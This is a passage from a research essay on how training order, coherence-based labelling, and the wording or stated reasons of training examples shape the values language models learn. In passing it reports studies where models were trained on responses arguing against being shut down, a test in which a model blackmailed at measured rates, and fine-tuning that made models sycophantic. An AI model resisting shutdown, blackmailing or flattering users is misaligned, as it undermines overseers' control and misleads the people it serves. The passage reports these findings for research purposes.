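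The larger group of answers doesn't always determine the result either. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which barely changed, although a simple count of the inputs would have predicted the opposite. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The experiment concerned style rather than moral judgments, and the researchers chose the clearest of three setups, so it shows only that a smaller group can determine the result.

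### Coherent labels for different groups

The most direct evidence about value labels comes from Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They used ICM to label claims about what particular groups think or prefer, such as whether most Brazilians would give a certain answer to a survey question. They then put the labelled claims in a chat model's prompt and tested it on new questions about the same group. They didn't fine-tune the model, so the results concern examples in a prompt. The table compares ICM's labels with labels taken from human data, for Llama 3.1 70B:

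| Dataset | Task | ICM labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict the most common survey answer in each of 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict the most common answer among US Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Predict which of two responses a type of user would prefer | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Write an answer that represents a political group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

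With no examples in the prompt, the model scored about 64% on the first dataset and 70% on the second, so the ICM labels helped about as much as the human ones, even though some were wrong. Depending on the country, between 72% and 89% of the ICM labels matched the survey. Results varied more across six models. ICM labels beat human ones in eight of 24 combinations of model and dataset, but on three of the four datasets the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM labels than with no examples.

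To test whether coherence itself made the difference, Mahbub and colleagues altered the ICM labels at random until they were less coherent but equally accurate. The altered labels did worse in 23 of the 24 combinations. The size of the effect is less clear, because they describe the gap on GlobalOpinionQA as roughly eight points, but their results for the four parts of that dataset average 71.7% for the original labels and 67.0% for the altered ones, a gap of 4.7 points.

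The comparison shows that accuracy isn't all that matters, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of coherence, because the two sets of labels also contain different kinds of errors. ICM makes errors that the model rates as plausible, whereas the errors in the altered labels are random and may confuse the model more. Wen and colleagues got a similar result on other tasks and suggested a similar explanation.

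In this study, ICM changes a judgment when it doesn't fit the model's picture of the group, which may be more consistent than the group's actual answers. The survey labels record the most common answer to each question separately, so they can contradict each other, as the judges' majority findings did. A search for coherence might then remove a contradiction that the group's majority answers really contain. The study doesn't test for this. It did find that ICM's labels brought significant gains for Democrats and Republicans in OpinionQA but not for Independents, whose answers may be harder to fit into one consistent picture.

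### A few answers from people

Mahbub and colleagues also added a little human input for the three countries where ICM had done worst. They split each country's questions into four parts and ran a separate search on each. In each part, they found the label that the others predicted least well, replaced it with the correct survey answer, and reran the search with that answer fixed. This used four human labels per country.

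For Nigeria, accuracy on new questions rose by 33 points to 70%, which implies that it started at about 37%. The coherence score fell, as we should expect, because a search that has to keep a certain answer can't use the labels that scored highest without that requirement. So the more coherent set of labels was a much worse guide to what Nigerians think.

The fixed answers play the same role as the first propositions on List's path, because all the other judgments have to fit them. Accuracy depended heavily on which questions were fixed. With the same number of human labels, accuracy for Nigeria reached only 42% when the questions were chosen at random and 37% when they were the ones on which the chat model was least confident. Choosing the labels that the others predicted least well gave the highest accuracy in all three countries, though the differences were smaller for Britain and Indonesia.

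The researchers used a single random seed (one fixed sequence of random choices) for these searches, so some of the improvement could come from the second search happening to take a better route rather than from the human answers. Repeating the experiment with many seeds would show how much of the gain is luck and how much the search depends on its path.

### Letting the most confident judgment stand

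ICM is too slow for large amounts of training data, so Wen and colleagues devised a faster version. The model first labels every example. Within each group of logically connected examples, the method keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes any others that conflict with it. It then divides the data into parts and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the rest. It repairs conflicts in the same way after each relabelling, and the whole cycle can repeat.

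The researchers used this version to train a reward model from 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. So labelling everything at the start doesn't always ruin the result. This may be because this version relabels many examples together, which may let it improve sets of labels that no single change would improve. Because this version relies on fine-tuning, its results may also depend on the order of the training data within each round.

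Revising judgments to fit the one the model is most confident in differs from finding the best overall repair. In the poem example, suppose the model accepts H (never say anything false) with probability 0.9, accepts H → N (if H, don't praise the bad poem) with probability 0.7, and rejects N with probability 0.8. The model is most confident in H, but neither of the other judgments conflicts with H on its own, so checking each one against H changes nothing and the contradiction among the three remains.

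A constraint solver, a program that finds answers that satisfy a set of logical conditions, could instead search for the consistent set of judgments with the highest product of probabilities. Denying the conditional gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, accepting N gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.126, and giving up H gives 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056. The solver would select the set that denies the conditional, and the assistant could go on praising the poem. If a different wording raised the probability of the conditional from 0.7 to 0.85, the product for denying it would fall to 0.108 and the product for accepting N would rise to 0.153. The solver would then select the set that accepts N, and the assistant would have to stop praising the poem.

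The two approaches can also give opposite answers when a developer wants a model to answer every wording of a question in the same way. Suppose the model says yes to one wording with probability 0.95 and no to four others with probability 0.8 each. If the developer keeps the most confident answer, the model learns to say yes to all five. If the developer chooses the answer with the highest product of probabilities, the model learns to say no, because the product for five noes is about 13 times the product for five yeses. With only the first wording and one of the others, both approaches would give yes. The product method's result therefore depends on how many wordings of each kind the developer happened to write. The confidence rule avoids this, but it can let one unusual wording overrule all the rest.

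## Does the order of training examples change the values a model learns?

Each batch of fine-tuning examples changes the model's weights a little, and a later batch can undo what an earlier one did, which List's procedure doesn't allow. Ordinary training also doesn't check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. So if the order of examples matters, logical implication between answers is probably not the reason, and List's theorems may not show when order matters.

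The order of training examples affects what a neural network learns. The forum post *the training example lie bracket* points out that an ideal learner would ignore the order of randomly drawn examples. For two small training steps, one can work out how much the order matters.

### Swapping two steps

Let θ be the model's weights, and let L₁ and L₂ be its losses on two training examples, where a higher loss means the model does worse. The gradient g₁ is the direction in which L₁ rises fastest. A training step on the first example moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − ηg₁, where η is the step size.

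The step on the second example then starts from a slightly different place, where its gradient has changed. The matrix of second derivatives, H₂, gives the size of this change, and the new gradient is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two steps together therefore lead to

θ₁₂ ≈ θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the same reasoning gives

θ₂₁ ≈ θ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₁g₂

The terms in η are the same in both orders and cancel when we subtract:

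θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the step size. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked the formula on real models and measured a gap 99% to 100% as large as predicted for step sizes up to 0.01.

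Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and a higher value makes it more likely to add a safety warning. One training example has the loss L₁ = ½(θ − 1)², which pulls the weight towards 1, and another has the loss L₂ = ½(θ + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. If the example in favor of the warning comes first, the weight goes up to 0.1 and then down to −0.01. In the other order, it goes down to −0.1 and then up to 0.01. The gap is 0.02, as the formula predicts, and the example that comes last has slightly more influence. With a step size of 0.01, the gap is only 0.0002.

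### Shuffled examples and separate stages

Over many training steps, the effect of order depends on how the examples are arranged. The table continues the one-weight example. The second column is for 50 steps on each training example, and the third is for 500 steps, each a tenth as large.

| Order | Final weight, step size 0.1 | Final weight, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps for the warning, then all against | −0.99 | −0.99 |
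| All steps against the warning, then all for | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Alternating, against comes last | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Alternating, for comes last | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Smaller steps nearly remove the effect of order when the examples alternate, but they make no difference when each example has a stage of its own. To reverse two stages of k steps each, every step in one stage has to change places with every step in the other, which takes k² swaps. Each swap moves the end point by roughly η² times the bracket, so the total is about (kη)² times the bracket. A developer who makes the steps smaller usually takes more of them, which leaves kη about the same. (This sum is accurate only for short stages, because the bracket changes as the weights move.)

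In a random shuffle, each kind of step comes first in about half the pairs, so most of these effects cancel. With 1,000 steps of each kind, the same approximation implies that a shuffled run typically ends less than 3% as far from the midpoint as a run that does all the steps of one kind first.

The optimizers that developers generally use keep a running average of past gradients, which complicates this. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), Sweeney shows that this average makes the effect of order proportional to the learning rate η instead of η² over a short run of steps. With AdamW, a common optimizer, the first gradient in a run of 16 steps has had about 81% of its full effect by the end, compared with only 10% for the last. The last gradient catches up over later steps, and repeated reshuffling can average out the effect of order.

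Even so, results can vary from one shuffle to another. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 different shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, a comparison based on one shuffle of each mixture favored the worse mixture about 44% of the time. The mixtures were almost equally good, which made them hard to rank, but a value judgment on which a model is nearly undecided could be just as sensitive to the order of training examples.

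The bracket's predictions also become less accurate as training stages get longer. Sweeney used the bracket to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. After one step on each dataset, the predictions were right at least 98% of the time for both instruction tuning and preference training. After 20 steps on each, they were right about 73% of the time for instruction tuning and 72% for preference training. In a separate set of 1,020 Llama trials, accuracy was 65% after 50 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. A real training stage can have thousands of steps, so researchers have to measure whether order matters there.

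### When the order of stages drops out

There is also a theoretical argument that the order of some training stages shouldn't matter for direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which train a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a fixed copy of the model called the reference.

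Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, consider a series of stages in which each stage uses the model it started from as its reference. They prove that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique, the final model is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(f₁(x, y) + f₂(x, y) + …)

Here π₀ is the original model and each f is the contribution of one dataset. Adding the contributions in a different order gives the same sum. If one dataset adds 2 to the log-odds of giving a warning and another subtracts 1, the log-odds end up 1 higher whichever comes first.

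Real training stops before the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues also tested models from four families. They divided a preference dataset into nine sources and trained the models on three, six or all nine of them in three different orders. Changing the order altered the models' preferences at most twice as much as retraining in the same order with a new random seed. This is good evidence that order effects can be modest. But the sources differed in where their prompts came from rather than in which values they favored, so their preferences may not have conflicted much.

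The formula removes order effects but doesn't make the judgments consistent. It computes a separate sum for each question, so if the combined datasets favor H, H → N and not-N, the model ends up with the contradictory poem judgments whatever the order. In this respect, exact preference training is more like voting on each question separately than like List's procedure. Requiring consistency could make the order matter again.

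### The same preference data in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, in both orders. They used DPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the trained model favors the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

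On HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences, later training weakened what the model had learned first. Harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% after harmlessness training to 61.4% after helpfulness training. In the other order, helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. The two final models were still much more alike than one would expect from these losses. The table shows final accuracy on HH-RLHF and on HelpSteer2, where the objectives were verbosity and coherence.

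| Objective | Final accuracy if trained first | Final accuracy if trained last |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 57.0% | 59.8% |

Three of the four objectives scored only 2 to 4 points higher when they came last, and harmlessness scored slightly higher when it came first. A model can forget something in both orders and still end up nearly the same, so forgetting is not the same as path dependence. But the averages may hide larger differences. Bhandari and colleagues found that a second training stage strengthened the model's preference on some pairs and weakened it on others, and two models with the same average could disagree about many individual pairs.

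On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, where the safety data gave a much stronger training signal, later helpfulness training did not weaken harmlessness. Harmlessness accuracy was 95.6% after harmlessness training and 95.9% after the helpfulness training that followed.

The second stage's gradients were also almost at right angles to those of the first objective, so the two objectives didn't directly oppose each other. The forgetting may have happened because the first stage leaves the weights near a minimum of the first objective's loss, where a large move in almost any direction raises that loss. The researchers also found no pairs with reversed labels in the two HH-RLHF datasets, and less than 1% of the prompts overlapped. The experiment therefore shows what happens when two objectives compete for the same weights, but it doesn't test judgments that contradict each other.

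### Values that later training leaves alone

Some studies have measured models' values during the usual sequence of training stages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

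Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. These shifts matched the data, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration.

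Later preference training on two standard datasets changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it. SimPO, one of their three methods, raised support on climate change by 0.27, although DPO changed the stances on the three topics they tabulate by at most 0.13.

The preferred and rejected responses in the standard datasets mostly expressed similar values and differed in style, so the later stage gave the model little training signal to change its stance. This would explain why the values that came first survived, without appealing to the priority-to-the-past rule. To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs did change the model's values. When the preferred responses agreed with the model's existing leaning on immigration, the probability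 of support rose by 0.53. When they opposed that leaning, the model moved only part of the way toward the position they expressed.

Another method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), fits priority to the past better. It barely changed the stance on immigration, even with the new pairs. PPO is a form of reward-model training that penalizes drift from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty therefore helps preserve earlier values when new data actually opposes them. However, a developer sets the penalty's strength, and it applies to all earlier behavior, consistent or not.

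The study always put supervised fine-tuning first, so it can't separate the effect of coming first from that of the method. Other models also changed more during preference training. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave four models 640 trolley problems before and after DPO. Afterward, all four were more inclined to save the larger group. The three larger models also relied more on rules and duties in their reasoning, while the smallest relied more on consequences.

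### Values that later training erodes

Other values are easier to lose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers instead. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

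A follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found that the loss depends on the later data. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model that had read similar documents, one on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and the other on 5,000 coding examples. The original model scored 60.2% on the 30 English questions in a later version of the test. The helpfulness copy scored 35.7%, and the coding copy scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original.

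This looks as if the most recent judgment took priority, but the study doesn't show that the helpfulness examples contradicted anything about animals. The helpfulness copy also scored lower than the original on a broader English test of moral reasoning (46.4% against 58.0%), so it may have learned a different way of answering rather than lost its concern for animals in particular.

Coding data also did harm under reinforcement learning. After that training, the coding copy scored 30.3% on the full multilingual test and the helpfulness copy scored 15.4%. The original model would have scored about 44% on the same questions, judging by its separate English and non-English scores.

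Research on facts suggests that even the format of later examples affects what a model retains. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others in a fixed order. It could still use the first fact 44% to 48% of the time when training presented the later facts through varied examples, but only 8% to 9% of the time when training just repeated statements of them. Some of the lost facts left a trace, in that the original statement remained more probable even though the model no longer answered questions about it. Values might behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test them.

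### Models that give the same answers but learn differently

In List's procedure, two agents that have accepted the same propositions, and have the same dispositions on the rest, will respond identically to whatever comes next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that this isn't true of language models. They made six versions of a partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion weights. They trained each on another 500 million words and word fragments from a different source, about 1% as much text as the model had already been trained on, and then fine-tuned all six identically.

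The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft replies and criticized those replies. Before DPO training, the version trained on this text last and the version trained on ordinary web text last behaved almost identically, scoring within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Both then received the same DPO training, which was meant to improve helpfulness. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.

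The researchers also trained two versions of the model on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. During later DPO training, the average score across three refusal tests fell by 21 points for the version trained on the safety text last and by 36 points for the version trained on it first. The difference is clear evidence of an order effect.

The result has features of both priority rules. Within pretraining, the more recent text had the larger effect, but that effect was to make the model's later behavior harder to change. A questionnaire given after fine-tuning would probably not have detected the difference, so identical answers on an agenda don't guarantee that two models will repair a contradiction in the same way.

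The study measured refusals rather than judgments about what is right, and the safety version also refused more harmless requests. The safety version's advantage shrank as the final text became a smaller share of training, from about 9 points at 1% to 3 points at 0.1% and half a point at about 0.01%. The difference at 0.1% was small compared with the variation between random seeds. A developer who adds a little safety text at the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore see no benefit.

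### Why some values last and others don't

Values learned earlier seem to last when later data contains little about them, when training penalizes movement away from the starting model, or when the later material relies on different weights. They seem to fade when a later stage is large and changes how the model answers similar questions. These results don't support a general rule that either the earliest or the latest training has the most influence. Much of this is inference from studies that used different models and measured different things.

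The comparison with priority rules also has a more basic flaw, because both rules matter only when judgments conflict. The stances in the *Value Drifts* study mostly survived standard preference training because there was little conflict, but the compassion scores fell after training on apparently unrelated material. Training can therefore erode a value that nothing contradicts, and it can also leave contradictory judgments unresolved.

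### Training on everything together

If training in separate stages causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to mix all the examples and train on them together. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after models had trained on six datasets in sequence, a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to identify whether a piece of information came from the first dataset or the last. In one version with Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right about 85% of the time. It did no better than guessing when the datasets were mixed from the start.

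Mixing can also help a model satisfy two objectives at once. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) analyzed DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning. In its simplified example, some settings of the weights are good for both objectives, but training on one and then the other doesn't reach them, because each stage optimizes only one objective.

Still, joint training isn't always more effective. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), when training updated all the weights, models that learned some tasks first and later revised what they had learned usually became more accurate than models that learned everything together. With LoRA, however, joint training was better for every OLMo checkpoint tested. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on helpfulness and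 harmlessness together often performed much worse than models trained on just one.

Mixing the examples also doesn't resolve a contradiction between them. In the one-weight example, alternating steps leave the weight close to 0, so the model is nearly undecided about the warning. On a connected agenda, mixed training could teach the model all three of the contradictory poem judgments. Shuffling greatly reduces the influence of order, but a developer still needs some other way to make the model's judgments consistent.

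### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on logically connected value judgments in different orders while also requiring its answers to be consistent. The poem agenda is small enough to test this directly. It has three propositions and therefore six orders:

1. Choose one checkpoint that accepts H and H → N but rejects N, and confirm that its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded.
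2. For each order, train a fresh copy in three stages, one for each proposition. Each stage uses examples of the checkpoint's original answer, with the same wordings and the same number of examples in every order.
3. Throughout training, penalize contradictory combinations of answers to the propositions covered so far.
4. Repeat every order with several random seeds.
5. Ask each final model about all three propositions in new wordings, and record its usual answers.

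The penalty shouldn't specify which answer has to change. If the researchers instead used List's rule to choose the labels, the theorem would guarantee an order effect in the labels, and the experiment would test only whether the model had learned those labels. They should also try several penalty strengths, since a weak penalty may leave the contradiction in place and a very strong one may make the model forget what it learned in earlier stages.

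Four of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers are consistent, assuming "if" has its usual meaning in logic. The theory predicts that only three of these will appear, the ones that change just one of the original judgments. These three are the Condorcet set if we treat the checkpoint's original answers as the majority's. The fourth rejects H and accepts N, which changes two judgments when changing one would have been enough.

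Training resembles priority to the past if the model drops the last proposition, and priority to the most recent if it drops the first. Counting the end states isn't enough to tell which rule training resembles, because both rules predict all three end states, each from two of the six orders.

The number of seeds needed depends on how noisy training is. Sweeney's formula for comparing two training setups gives about 15.7(σ/Δ)² seeds for each, where σ is the variation caused by shuffling and Δ is the difference to be detected. If σ and Δ are equal, each order needs 16 seeds, or 96 runs in all. If Δ is half of σ, each order needs 63. These figures assume a continuous measure, such as the probability of accepting H. A small pilot would have to check whether they are adequate for counting end states.

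Some comparison runs would make the results easier to interpret. Shuffled training with the same penalty would show how much the separate stages matter, and staged training without the penalty would show whether the contradiction disappears by itself. The researchers should also ask the trained models about a few unrelated moral propositions on which the checkpoint is consistent. List's theorem implies that training order shouldn't reverse those answers, so if it does, ordinary forgetting is at least part of the explanation.

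The table-saw agenda would be a harder test. Its five propositions allow 32 combinations of answers, eight of them consistent, and the theory predicts that training will end in one of four. It also predicts that the assistant will add the warning in 92 of the 120 orders. If a model reached the same four end states but in proportions very different from those predicted, that would suggest that the theory identifies the possible repairs but not how training leads to one rather than another. If runs with the same order ended differently as often as runs with different orders, chance would explain the results better than path dependence.

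## Does the wording of training examples change the values a model learns?

Two copies of a model trained on the same verdicts in the same order may still learn different values if their developers present those verdicts differently. The developers can word a case differently, with one asking whether the assistant may "flatter" the writer of a bad poem and the other asking whether it may "encourage" them. They can also choose different propositions to ask about, or attach a reason to a verdict, such as "praise the poem, because beginners need confidence". People call all three framing, but they work differently. There are exact theorems about the choice of propositions, whereas what we know about wording and reasons comes from experiments.

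### Choosing which propositions to ask about

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank with three board members, two of whom think that prices won't rise. The chair wants the board to conclude that they will, so the chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. Two members vote yes on each, and together these answers imply that prices will rise, even though no member has changed their mind.

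A developer could accidentally do the same thing to annotators. Suppose seven annotators judge the poem agenda. H is a ban on all falsehood, N is a ban on praising the bad poem, and H → N means that the first ban implies the second. Three annotators accept all three propositions, two accept only H, and two accept only H → N. The developer takes a majority vote on each proposition and, if the results conflict, uses the consistent set of judgments closest to them.

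| What the developer asks about | Result | May the assistant praise the poem? |
|---|---|---|
| N | Rejected 4–3 | Yes |
| H; N | H accepted 5–2, N rejected 4–3 | Yes |
| H; H → N; N | All accepted, because this set has the fewest disagreements with the annotators | No |
| "Both H and H → N" as one proposition; N | Both rejected 4–3 | Yes |
| H; "H if and only if N" | Both accepted 5–2, which implies N | No |

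Adding H → N to the agenda reverses the judgment on N, and merging the two principles into one proposition reverses it back. The agendas in the second and last rows are a more surprising pair, because anyone who has answered the questions in one has implicitly answered those in the other. Dietrich calls such agendas equivalent and describes them as the same decision problem in different frames.

A better voting rule won't solve this. Dietrich shows that if the result on a proposition must never depend on what else is on the agenda, it can depend only on the votes on that proposition. On some agendas, including any ranking of three or more options, the only such rule that always gives complete and consistent results, and respects complete agreement among the sources, is to copy one fixed source. Suppose we also want to protect conclusions that follow from the accepted judgments without being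 on the agenda, as in the central bank example. Then, on any agenda with more than one question, either one source decides everything or the outcome is the same whatever the sources think.

A more modest aim is to prevent the choice of agenda from reversing any judgment, stated or implied, that all the sources share. A rule can achieve this by always adopting one source's full set of judgments, even if it picks a different source each time. But a rule that also meets the first requirement must again follow the same source every time, unless the agenda has at most two questions or only asks where to draw a line on a single scale. For most agendas, then, a developer who combines several people's judgments has to defend the list of questions as well as the voting rule.

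Dietrich's analysis assumes that each source's own judgments stay the same whatever the agenda contains. If reading H makes an annotator think differently about N, the choice of questions can also affect the result in a way the theorems don't cover.

### The same content in different words

Changing only the tone of the training responses can affect more than a model's tone. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase existing responses to be warmer and more empathetic, then fine-tuned several models on them. The models became more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and made more mistakes on factual and medical questions. However, warmth is arguably a value in itself, so the rephrasing may have changed more than the wording.

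De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this more directly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took responses by GPT-4.1 that expressed concern for animals and had two models rewrite them to make the reasons clearer: GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B, the small model they were going to train. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced more concern for animals than training on Qwen's own, but it also reduced Qwen's accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They found the same pattern with a second set of responses, in which the assistant argued against being shut down.

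De la Fuente and Conmy say the two versions match in content, but one rewriter may have stated the reasons more explicitly, and their other experiments suggest that this matters. Neither experiment changes only how a moral case is described, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's changed only whether outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths. So the evidence that rewording alone changes what a model learns is suggestive at best.

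### Adding a reason

The evidence on reasons is stronger. In their simplest experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on solutions to mathematics problems that put the final answer in a box, then tested whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the solutions alone, and 94.5% of the time when every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. The rate was about as high when the training gave the model no direct signal to produce the boxed answer.

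However, a sentence unrelated to boxes, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. The content of the stated policy therefore accounts for between 32 and 73 points of the effect, depending on the filler used for comparison, and the rest seems to come from simply adding a sentence.

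De la Fuente and Conmy tested a value, concern for animals, rather than a formatting habit such as boxing answers. They kept the practical advice in each training response the same and varied the reasons. One version explained the advice by the animals' suffering, and the other gave ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the first version expressed more concern for animals. It did not start bringing up animals in answers about programming, so it had learned something about when their suffering was relevant. The score measured expressed concern, though, and a model could learn to talk more about suffering without changing its advice.

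Developers can also explain the behavior they want before training a model on examples of it. Model spec midtraining, a method Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog, does this by first training the model on synthetic documents that contain the explanations. In one experiment, two copies of a model trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set appealing to affordability and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then trained on identical examples of those preferences, and each generalized towards the value in its own documents. The documents discuss these values directly, so some of the difference may come from training on them rather than from a change in what the model learned from the cheese examples.

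Anthropic has found a similar pattern with its own model. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that demonstrations of good behavior were often insufficient, and that some of the best results came from teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others. One test gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail. According to a secondhand summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on responses that included ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%.

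These results make sense if we think of a training example as evidence for a principle. A safety warning in an answer about a table saw fits the principle that preventing injuries justifies a warning, but it also fits the principle that answers about tools should always carry one. Only the first principle would extend to advice about medicines. Including the reason for the warning in the example indicates which principle the model should learn.

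The reason given for a verdict is part of a training example's content, so a developer should want it to affect what the model learns. But an annotator who defends a verdict with the first argument that comes to mind may teach the model a principle that nobody chose. The filler sentences show that text with no relevant content can also have a large effect.

### Training on one value changes others

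Arora and colleagues measured these side effects for 15 values, including honesty, creativity and deception. For each value, they collected pairs of responses in which only one expressed the value, and used DPO to train eight open-weight models to prefer that response. They then gave the models 6,360 prompts to write about political issues, and used another model to list the values in each reply.

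Related values tended to appear together. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, those trained for creativity expressed innovation, and those trained for honesty expressed transparency. Other effects were less predictable. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused harmful requests more often, but those trained for creativity became less safe than those trained for violence or deception. Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more validating.

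Training does not account for all of this, because the models were also instructed to express the value in question. In models that had already had instruction training, the 15 values appeared in about 3% of replies on average. Value training alone raised this to about 4%, while the instruction alone raised it to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. Value training had a clearer effect on models that had learned only from general text. Some of the overlap may also come from the data, since people who write honest responses often write transparent ones, and a model that copies them will learn both.

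Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, looked for side effects in a different way. They had four models judge actions that support or violate one of 56 specific values, before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken a target value. They grouped the results into ten broad values, such as security, power and tradition, and measured whether one value tended to rise or fall in the same scenarios where another rose. For most of the models they changed only the examples in the prompt, but they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B.

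Chen and Shen found that two interventions with similar effects on the target value could differ in how much they changed the model's other values. When they trained Qwen to care less about power, the best DPO checkpoint moved the target by 0.125 (on a scale from −1 to 1), while the best supervised checkpoint moved it by only 0.029. Four of the six supervised checkpoints moved it slightly in the wrong direction. DPO also changed the other values somewhat more. DPO had the higher gain in these figures, although Chen and Shen write that supervised training did.

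The side effects may be quite small. Chen and Shen's overall score combines the correlations between all ten values, and most of their scores fall between 0.09 and 0.15. Their published formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so presumably they left those out. In that case, a score of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values, which is close to zero. A few values could still be strongly connected even though the average is weak, and conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most with others.

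If training a model on one value shifts its other values in a regular pattern, a developer can at least anticipate these side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained models on one value at a time and recorded how far each of the others shifted. The pattern was similar across models and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.76.

### Order effects in human moral judgment

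People's moral judgments also depend on how cases are presented, even among professional philosophers. The best-known evidence uses two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, showed cases like these to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or a similar case, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, 24% of participants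 rated the two cases the same if they saw Switch first, and 45% did if they saw Push first.

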